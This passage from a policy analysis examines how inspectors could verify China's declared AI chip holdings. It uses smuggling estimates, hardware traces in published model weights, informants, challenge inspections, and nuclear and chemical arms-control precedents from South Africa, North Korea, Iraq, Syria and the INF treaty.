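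Nvidia did not deny the finding. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that governments, researchers and the media had found only insignificant diversion, less than half a percent in recent court cases, and that this was tiny compared with the computing power China already has at home. The spokesperson also said that tens of millions of GPUs were in service in approved countries. Half a percent of 20 million GPUs is 100,000, and court cases include only detected smuggling.

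Companies also reveal what hardware they use in their job advertisements. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* describes a ByteDance vacancy for an engineer to speed up its language models with CUDA and TensorRT-LLM, which are Nvidia software. This is good evidence that ByteDance runs its models on Nvidia chips, but the advertisement doesn't show how many it has, and they could be H20s bought legally.

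### Traces of hardware in published models

In November 2026, the researcher Will DePue claimed that an AI model's published files can reveal what kind of chip its developer started it on. His Unemployment Labs report, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, lists six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group as matching Blackwell chips, which need an American licence for export to China. It matches earlier models from the same companies to the older Hopper generation.

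The method relies on the random starting values given to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Software produces these values from a single number called a seed and divides the work among the chip's processor cores, so the number of cores affects where each value ends up. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives a simplified example in which one worker fills positions 1, 49 and 97 when there are 48 workers, but positions 1, 41 and 81 when there are 40. Hopper chips have 132 active cores, B200s and B300s have 148, and GB200s and GB300s have 152.

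Training changes most of the weights, but some keep their starting values, such as those for symbols that never appear in the training data. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduce these leftovers. He then ran the two best-known cases on real chips:

- For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights exactly. An H100 reproduced none of them, though it did reproduce the surviving values of the older DeepSeek-V3. Changing the seed by one destroyed the match.
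- For Moonshot's Kimi K3, a rented GB200 reproduced all 13 of the surviving rows he tested.

The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Chance does not plausibly explain the matches for the six models. Unemployment Labs calculates that the best accidental match in a search this large would be about 8 standard deviations above random variation, while the best match for each of the six was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it.

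AMD's MI300X could produce the same layouts if someone switched on only 148 or 152 of its 304 compute units. DePue ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash by checking values that AMD and Nvidia chips would round differently. Of 377 such values, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. For the other five models, he considers AMD very unlikely but has not excluded it. The remaining uncertainty matters little for export controls, since the AMD chip is restricted too.

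It is less clear what the fingerprint means for an inventory. It identifies the chip that produced the starting values, but a developer could have created these on one machine and trained the model on another. The files also don't record where the chip was, and Chinese companies could legally rent Blackwells abroad when they made these models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. In July 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s and had also used GB300s in Thailand. DePue's result is consistent with either allegation. DePue called the evidence "conclusive" in a post on X, quoted in The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026), but his report says that it supports training on Blackwells without proving it.

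The estimates of quantity are even weaker. DePue calculates from the size of each model and its training data that each training run needed roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwells for two to three months. His ranges for individual models run from 200 to 8,000 chips, and according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, the report expresses no confidence in the counts. Even if every run had its own cluster, the best estimates add up to fewer than 10,000 chips, about 2% of Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips. The finding therefore doesn't help in choosing between high and low estimates of smuggling.

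Independent checks were limited in mid-November. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, DePue said that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, whom he did not name, had verified the results. Soha adds that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips, and that the public code covered five sets of weights but not DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro. Kasanmascheff instead reports that DePue offers the scripts to reviewers on request. A full replication should be fairly easy for anyone who can rent a B300, since the model files are public.

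If the result holds up, inspectors could use it to ask specific questions. For example, if China's register and its schedule of rented chips listed no Blackwells for Moonshot, Kimi K3 would be good evidence that the register or the schedule, or both, was incomplete. Inspectors could then ask to see Moonshot's rental contracts or, if it had none, the chips themselves.

The method may not work for long. Developers can avoid the trace by creating the starting values on an ordinary processor or by overwriting the unused weights. A US official had already predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of American chips before releasing its new model, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. DePue found no such trace in the later DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, though the reason is unknown.

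He also needs published weights. For models that outsiders can only query, *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* proposes a way to identify the chip type and software from the model's behaviour. This could help inspectors check what kind of chip a company uses to serve its customers, but it would not count or locate the chips.

### Informants and interviews

Informants, like satellites, are more likely to reveal a large hidden cluster than a locked warehouse of boxed chips, because more people know about the cluster. If each person independently has a 1% chance of telling an outsider in a given year, a secret shared by 200 people has an 87% chance of leaking within the year (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), while a warehouse known to five people has a 5% chance of being revealed. The 1% is invented for illustration, and people who work together are not independent, since one frightening arrest could silence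 all of them.

The DeepSeek case shows both the value and the limits of such sources. The earlier account of Blackwell servers taken apart abroad and sent to DeepSeek came from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). Nvidia called the claims "far-fetched" (Alleyne, *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims ‘Far-Fetched’*, 2025). DePue's later analysis of DeepSeek V4 supports the sources on the type of chip but can't confirm that anyone smuggled the chips into China. The official quoted by The Decoder said the chips were believed to be in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, which is specific enough for an inspector to check, but no one has published evidence for it.

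An informant's report is most useful when it includes something inspectors can check, such as an address, a photograph of a serial number or the name of a haulage company. Without such details, inspectors can't tell an honest witness from someone lying for a reward or out of a grudge. Rewards could still be worth offering. At the October 2026 price of more than $110,000 per H200 in mainland China, 10,000 hidden H200s would be worth over $1.1 billion, so a reward of 1% would exceed $11 million. Money alone won't persuade someone who expects to go to prison for revealing state secrets, so an agreement would also need to protect witnesses and, in serious cases, get them and their families out of the country.

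Inspectors can also learn from interviewing people who don't intend to reveal anything. Technicians at declared sites know where old servers went, and drivers know where they delivered them. Inspectors can question them separately, without their managers, and check whether their accounts agree with one another and with the transfer records. Ten people would find it hard to tell a consistent false story about 1,000 scrapped chips. Witnesses may have rehearsed, though, and if Beijing insists on having an official in the room, inspectors can infer little from a witness's silence.

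### Challenge inspections

Inspectors eventually have to visit a site to check a suspicion that it holds undeclared chips. A challenge inspection lets one party demand access at short notice to any site, declared or not. Scher and colleagues include these inspections among their methods for locating chips, along with whistleblowers and power-use monitoring.

Notice of an inspection has to be very short. If two workers can remove an eight-chip server in 15 minutes, five pairs could strip a 1,000-chip cluster in just over six hours and load it onto one or two lorries. Fifty pairs could do the same for 10,000 chips. They could not remove the substation and cooling plant in that time, so an empty hall would still look suspicious. A warehouse that had held boxed chips would leave no such traces. Inspectors should have the right to watch the exits from the moment they request access, and satellites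 can help until they arrive.

Military sites are the hardest to search because a government has good reasons to keep foreigners out even when it has no hidden chips. The United States would face the same demand for access. It would not let Chinese inspectors move freely through the National Security Agency's data centre in Utah, which reportedly has a 65-megawatt power supply, enough for about 46,000 H100s.

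The usual compromise is managed access, in which the host may cover equipment or close off rooms but must find another way to answer the inspectors' question. At a base with 50 buildings, inspectors could first measure the power supply to each building and rule out those with too little to run a cluster of the size they suspect. They could then choose a few of the remaining buildings at random and look only for AI servers, with everything else covered. Measuring power would not help them find chips in storage, so they would have to open crates.

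A state may still refuse. How much a refusal should raise suspicion depends on how often honest states would refuse too:

chance of hidden chips after a refusal = p × v ÷ (p × v + (1 − p) × h)

Here p is the chance, before the request, that the state is a violator, v is the chance that a violator would refuse, and h is the chance that an honest state would refuse. The table uses assumed values of 10% for p and 90% for v. The values of h are guesses.

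| Request | Honest states that refuse | Chance of hidden chips after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial warehouse | 2% | 83% |
| Military site, full access | 30% | 25% |
| Military site, managed access | 5% | 67% |

Refusing inspectors entry to a commercial warehouse would be close to admitting that it holds undeclared chips. If inspectors asked for full access to a military site, however, three in four refusals would come from states with nothing to hide. Managed access, which lets the host cover sensitive equipment, removes most of the honest reasons to refuse, so a refusal becomes stronger evidence of hidden chips. But a violator might accept the visit and hide chips under the covers, so a visit that finds none is less reassuring.

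An agreement could penalize a state for refusing inspectors access to a site, without requiring proof that the site holds undeclared chips. It could count the site as holding as many chips as its power supply could run, and deduct that number from the state's allowance. A base with a 5-megawatt supply would count as about 3,600 H100e until inspectors got in. This would give honest states a reason to find some acceptable form of access. The rule would not address boxed chips, which need no power supply, and under a strict halt there might be no allowance to deduct from.

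## How earlier declarations of weapons and materials were checked

Inspectors have tried several times to establish what a state holds from a declaration that might be false. These attempts produced the distinction between correctness and completeness. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from the American national laboratory PNNL, former staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recall debating in the early 1990s whether a correct declaration was also complete. They decided that inspectors had to check completeness separately.

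### South Africa's uranium

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. On 30 October it gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material and facilities, which did not mention the bombs. The inspectors had to find out whether any highly enriched uranium was missing.

An enrichment plant divides natural uranium into a small product rich in uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need, and a much larger amount of depleted waste. Enrichment neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so apart from losses in the plant:

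uranium-235 in the product = uranium-235 fed in − uranium-235 in the waste

The plant's staff had measured the valuable product carefully but the waste badly. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, gives about 371,000 kilograms of waste that was 0.456% uranium-235, with a standard error of 0.071 percentage points. That is about 1,690 kilograms of uranium-235, with a standard error of 263 kilograms. Two standard errors is 526 kilograms, not far below the roughly 650 kilograms that Cochran thinks South Africa declared in its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's significant quantity for this material is 25 kilograms, so measurement error alone could have hidden enough for about 21 bombs. The actual discrepancy was less than a fifth of those 526 kilograms, according to the South African figures Cochran cites, but even 100 kilograms would be four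 significant quantities.

Better calculations could not settle the matter, so the inspectors turned to operating records. South Africa had to keep records for only five years, but many dated from the mid-1970s. The inspectors used hand calculators to reconstruct 15 years of operation, then compared the results with electricity use, transfers between plants and periods when the machinery was off. According to PNNL's interviewees, laboratories in several countries also dated samples of the paper and ink, and one inspector came to trust the records partly because the people who wrote them had recognisable habits.

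The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (September 1992) reported "no evidence" that South Africa's declared inventory was incomplete, although the uranium-235 balances of both enrichment plants still showed discrepancies. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that the highly enriched uranium the pilot plant could have produced was consistent with the declared amount. The discrepancy at the larger plant, which made only low-enriched uranium, was still unresolved. By then inspectors had made 22 trips and carried out more than 150 inspections.

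The inspectors had meanwhile missed South Africa's bomb programme. In 1992 they visited a military site in the Kalahari desert, where they saw a corrugated metal building and heard that the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. They found no evidence of nuclear testing. In March 1993 the South African president revealed the programme. Its engineers had drilled two shafts at the site for a nuclear test. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the dismantling committee, says they put a corrugated iron shed over one of the shafts in 1987. The inspectors had probably stood on top of that shaft. They were still right about the uranium, and no bomb had ever exploded at the site.

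South Africa also kept the names of some foreign uranium suppliers confidential and withheld the shipping documents, so the inspectors relied on samples and processing records. This is a useful precedent for letting the owners of smuggled chips leave out the supplier's name.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea submitted its inventory on 4 May 1992. It declared a small amount of plutonium, roughly 100 grams according to the physicist David Albright, and said it had separated this from damaged reactor fuel in a single campaign in 1990.

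Plutonium contains evidence of how and when it was produced. The mix of isotopes depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium at a known rate. Chemical separation removes the americium already there, so the amount that has built up since shows when the separation took place. Evidence from the separation waste should agree with evidence from the plutonium.

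In North Korea, the declared plutonium was inconsistent with the nuclear waste. Inspectors inferred from the waste that some plutonium was undeclared, and from the declared plutonium that there was waste they had not seen. In a Security Council briefing published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix, the agency's director general, compared the plutonium and the waste to two gloves that don't match. The samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium in several campaigns instead of one, but inspectors could not tell from them whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

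The former staff told PNNL that the North Koreans had let inspectors take the samples without realising how much they could reveal. North Korea was much less willing to open two sites that seemed to contain nuclear waste. In September 1992 officials briefly saw one of them, a building under military control that appeared to have only one storey. Satellite pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. At the other site, workers had covered the ground with earth and planted trees.

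North Korea said the sites were military and objected to the IAEA's use of information from a third party. The agency formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty on 12 March, and the agency's board found it in non-compliance on 1 April. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) bases this finding on the refusal of access and adds that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. The report does not establish how much plutonium was hidden.

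Inspectors took 11 months to reach that finding, but they never established the amount. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading fuel rods from the reactor, and Blix warned that the chance to set aside the rods needed to reconstruct the reactor's history would disappear "within days", according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). Nautilus Institute's *The DPRK Enrichment Program* recounts that a later agreement froze the plants until North Korea expelled the last inspectors in December 2002. Evidence could also be lost in a dispute over chips, since a factory can delete its logs or scrap its rejected dies while diplomats argue over access. An agreement should therefore require both sides to preserve this evidence from the day they sign.

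### Iraq's imports and missing weapons

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites but did not discover the weapons programme Iraq was running elsewhere. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1995) describes how the aftermath of the war exposed the limits of this system. After the war, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that it did. Iraq declared chemical weapons and missiles in April 1991 but denied having a biological weapons programme.

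Import records exposed that denial as false. UNSCOM learned from suppliers that Iraq had imported, mostly in 1988, about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq said the medium was for hospitals, but they needed only a tiny fraction of that amount, and inspectors could find only about 22 tonnes. In July 1995, four years after its first declaration, Iraq admitted making biological agents. In August, after a senior official defected, it also admitted filling weapons with them.

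Suppliers' records were even more useful for checking missiles. The Soviet Union had sold Iraq 819 Scuds, and by 1997 UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of them using Soviet information, Iraqi records and the dug-up remains of missiles that Iraq had destroyed in secret. UNSCOM was less successful in accounting for warheads, fuel and the missiles that Iraq had built itself.

Other gaps remained because Iraq had destroyed many weapons in 1991 without inspectors present and had kept poor records of the destruction. In January 2003 Blix, who by then led UNSCOM's successor, told the Security Council that an Iraqi air force document recorded 13,000 chemical bombs dropped between 1983 and 1988, during the war with Iran. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 in those years. The other 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. The following month Blix warned against concluding that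 these weapons still existed.

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. Their investigators, the Iraq Survey Group, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and found no sign that it had resumed production. American troops found roughly 5,000 chemical munitions in the years after the invasion, but these were scattered leftovers made before 1991, and many had corroded. The accounts were wrong, but Iraq did not have the active arsenal that many governments had inferred from them.

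### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2026) confirms that all the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014 have since been destroyed.

Syria had amended its declaration 17 times by September 2021 because of investigators' discoveries, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). The government of Bashar al-Assad had made 20 amendments by the time it fell in December 2024, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). An amendment can be an honest correction, but a government that amends only when inspectors find something is probably admitting as little as it can. Investigators also concluded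 that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017, so Syria had either kept some or made more. When Syria missed a 90-day deadline to explain, the other member states suspended its voting rights (Al-Bab, 2025). In March 2026, seven of the 26 issues that inspectors had raised since 2014 were resolved (OPCW, 2026).

The change of government in Syria helped inspectors most. Alma Center's *Syria's Unresolved Chemical Weapons Threat* reports that by November 2025 inspectors had visited 19 sites, only four of which Syria had previously declared, and had collected more than 6,000 documents. In May 2026, with the new authorities' support, they found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets (AFP, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). Kimball's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* (2026) describes a new Syrian plan to get rid of what remains. More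 than 12 years after Syria's first declaration, nobody has yet confirmed that the declaration is complete.

### American and Soviet missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. The two countries exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and sites, then visited the listed sites in July and August 1988 to check the numbers. By mid-1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. START I, signed in 1991, similarly limited long-range weapons, and its baseline inspections took four months in 1995. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that these inspections mostly involved simple measurement and finds no known major failure in either treaty's verification system.

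Stored missiles were harder to check than deployed ones. The United States could count launchers and bases fairly well by satellite but could not see how many spare missiles were in storage, and its agencies disagreed about the number. The Soviet Union declared 826 intermediate-range missiles, of which 356 were not deployed. A treaty that covered only missiles ready for launch would have missed 43% of them, just as a count of installed chips would miss those still in boxes.

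The negotiators dealt with this in several ways:

- The INF declaration covered stored missiles and the places that held them. Each side had to notify the other when it moved them.
- American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk around the clock, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.
- The INF Treaty also banned flight tests and required both sides to destroy the launchers, so a hidden missile would have been hard to use and would slowly have become less reliable.
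- START I allowed each side 250 stored missiles of the types that mobile launchers fire, and gave every missile of those types a unique identifier. For most other long-range missiles it limited the launchers and set no cap on the number in storage.

Inspections at the declared Soviet sites did not reveal dozens of SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe, which the INF Treaty banned. The East German government disclosed in 1990 that it had some, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have them too. The Soviet Union said it had transferred the missiles before signing the treaty and no longer owned them. An inventory could miss Chinese companies' chips in Malaysia in the same way.

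### How far the cases apply to chips

| Case | Cooperation | Records | Physical evidence | Size | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Good on uranium, late on bombs | 15 years of plant records | Isotopes, waste | Ingots in a vault, tonnes of waste | 2 years |
| North Korea | Some access, then refusal | Inadequate | Isotopes, waste | Plutonium smaller than a fist, bulky waste | 11 months, amount never settled |
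| Iraq | Under compulsion | Suppliers' good, its own poor | Remains of weapons | From powder to 11-metre missiles | 13 years |
| Syria | Poor until 2024 | Repeatedly amended | Chemical traces, munitions | Shells, bombs and drums | Over 12 years, unfinished |
| INF and START | Equal duties on both sides | Exchanged lists | Missiles, launchers and bases | Missiles up to 20 metres or more | Baseline rounds of 2 and 4 months |
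| AI chips in China | Unknown | Good for legal sales, poor for smuggling | Heat and power, only while running | A few kilograms or less | Not yet tried |

Chips have no counterpart to the plutonium isotopes that inspectors measured in samples from North Korea. Inspectors can learn nothing about undeclared H100s by examining declared ones. The nearest substitute is a material balance for chips, which checks that the quantities of wafers, memory and finished packages are consistent. But this relies on factory records, which people can rewrite, whereas North Korea could not change the rate at which plutonium decays. In both cases, a new technique works best before the other side knows about it, so the traces of Blackwell hardware in published AI models may be as short-lived an advantage as the samples from North Korea were.

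Chips are also easier to hide than the nuclear comparison first suggests. A few kilograms of plutonium fit in a fist, but Blix told the Security Council that separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, which needs proper storage. A boxed chip gives inspectors nothing comparable to look for until its owner installs it, and, unlike a missile, it does not depend on a launcher or a flight test for its value.

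The Scuds are the most encouraging parallel. They came from one seller, could be identified individually and arrived in known numbers, much like the H20s that Nvidia legally sold to China. UNSCOM accounted for all but 0.24% of the Scuds. If inspectors did as well with the 1.8 million H100e inside China, about 4,400 H100e would be unaccounted for, a third of the significant quantity for a training limit of 10²⁶ operations. But Soviet records listed Iraq as the buyer, while Nvidia's records for a smuggled chip probably list a company outside China. Huawei's chips are more like the missiles Iraq built itself, which UNSCOM never fully accounted for.

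Import records can expose unexplained chips much as they exposed unexplained growth medium in Iraq. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests looking for imports of AI chips that far exceed what a region's declared facilities need. It also notes that a state could evade this check by making chips at home or using older ones. Iraqi hospitals had no plausible use for so much growth medium, but a large excess of chips would be weaker evidence of concealment because Chinese companies have ordinary commercial reasons to stockpile them.

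Because chips come from few factories, serial numbers could also help to estimate domestic output. Allied statisticians did this with German tanks in the Second World War. If a maker numbers its products in order from 1, and investigators see k serial numbers at random with a highest value of m, the estimate is:

total made = m + m ÷ k − 1

Statisticians used serial numbers to estimate that Germany made 327 tanks in August 1942. German records later showed 342, while conventional intelligence had estimated 1,550. By the same method, if the highest serial number in a sample of 50 Ascend chips were 784,000, the estimated total would be about 800,000. But Huawei may not number its chips in order, and it could scramble the numbers once it knew that anyone was looking. Even a perfect estimate would show only how many chips were made, not where they went.

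South Africa's records are a more doubtful model for China. They came from one state corporation that ran two enrichment plants, and the ink showed how old they were. Chinese chip records are mostly electronic, which makes them easier to alter, and they are spread among so many owners that many will be missing even where no one is hiding anything. South Africa had also already given up its bombs and wanted inspectors to believe it, whereas China would be declaring chips that its companies still want to use.

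### Accepting a false declaration and misreading poor records

Inspectors and governments can accept a false declaration, or treat a gap in the records as proof that a state is hiding something. Both errors happened with Iraq. Before 1991, inspections of declared sites gave false reassurance while Iraq was secretly trying to build a nuclear bomb. The discovery of that effort made governments much more suspicious, and in 2003 several of them treated gaps in Iraq's records as evidence of weapons.

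The formula used earlier for refused challenge inspections also applies to unexplained gaps. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a state is hiding chips, and that 90% of states hiding chips would have a gap of the size found. If 60% of honest states would also have one, because they keep poor records, the gap raises the chance of hidden chips only to 14%. If just 2% of honest states would have one, the chance rises to 83%. These percentages are invented, but they show why it was reasonable to be patient about South Africa's discrepancy and not about North Korea's. Poorly measured waste routinely causes discrepancies at honest plants, but if North Korea had separated plutonium in only one campaign, as it claimed, its samples should not have pointed to several.

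A shortfall of 100,000 H100e that Chinese companies attributed to scrapped chips would resemble the South African case, because it is within the range of ordinary losses estimated earlier. Finding a shipment of H200s at a site its owner had declared empty would be much stronger evidence of concealment, even if the shipment amounted to only 1,000 H100e.

Inspectors in Iraq used "unaccounted for" to describe gaps in the country's records, but many people took it to mean that Iraq still had the weapons. The IAEA was more careful with North Korea, where it reported the refusal of access as a violation but did not claim to know how much plutonium the country had. Inspectors of a chip register should likewise report missing records and refused access separately from any conclusion about hidden chips. This is particularly important under a treaty like the draft by Scher and colleagues, which permits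 military strikes as a last resort.
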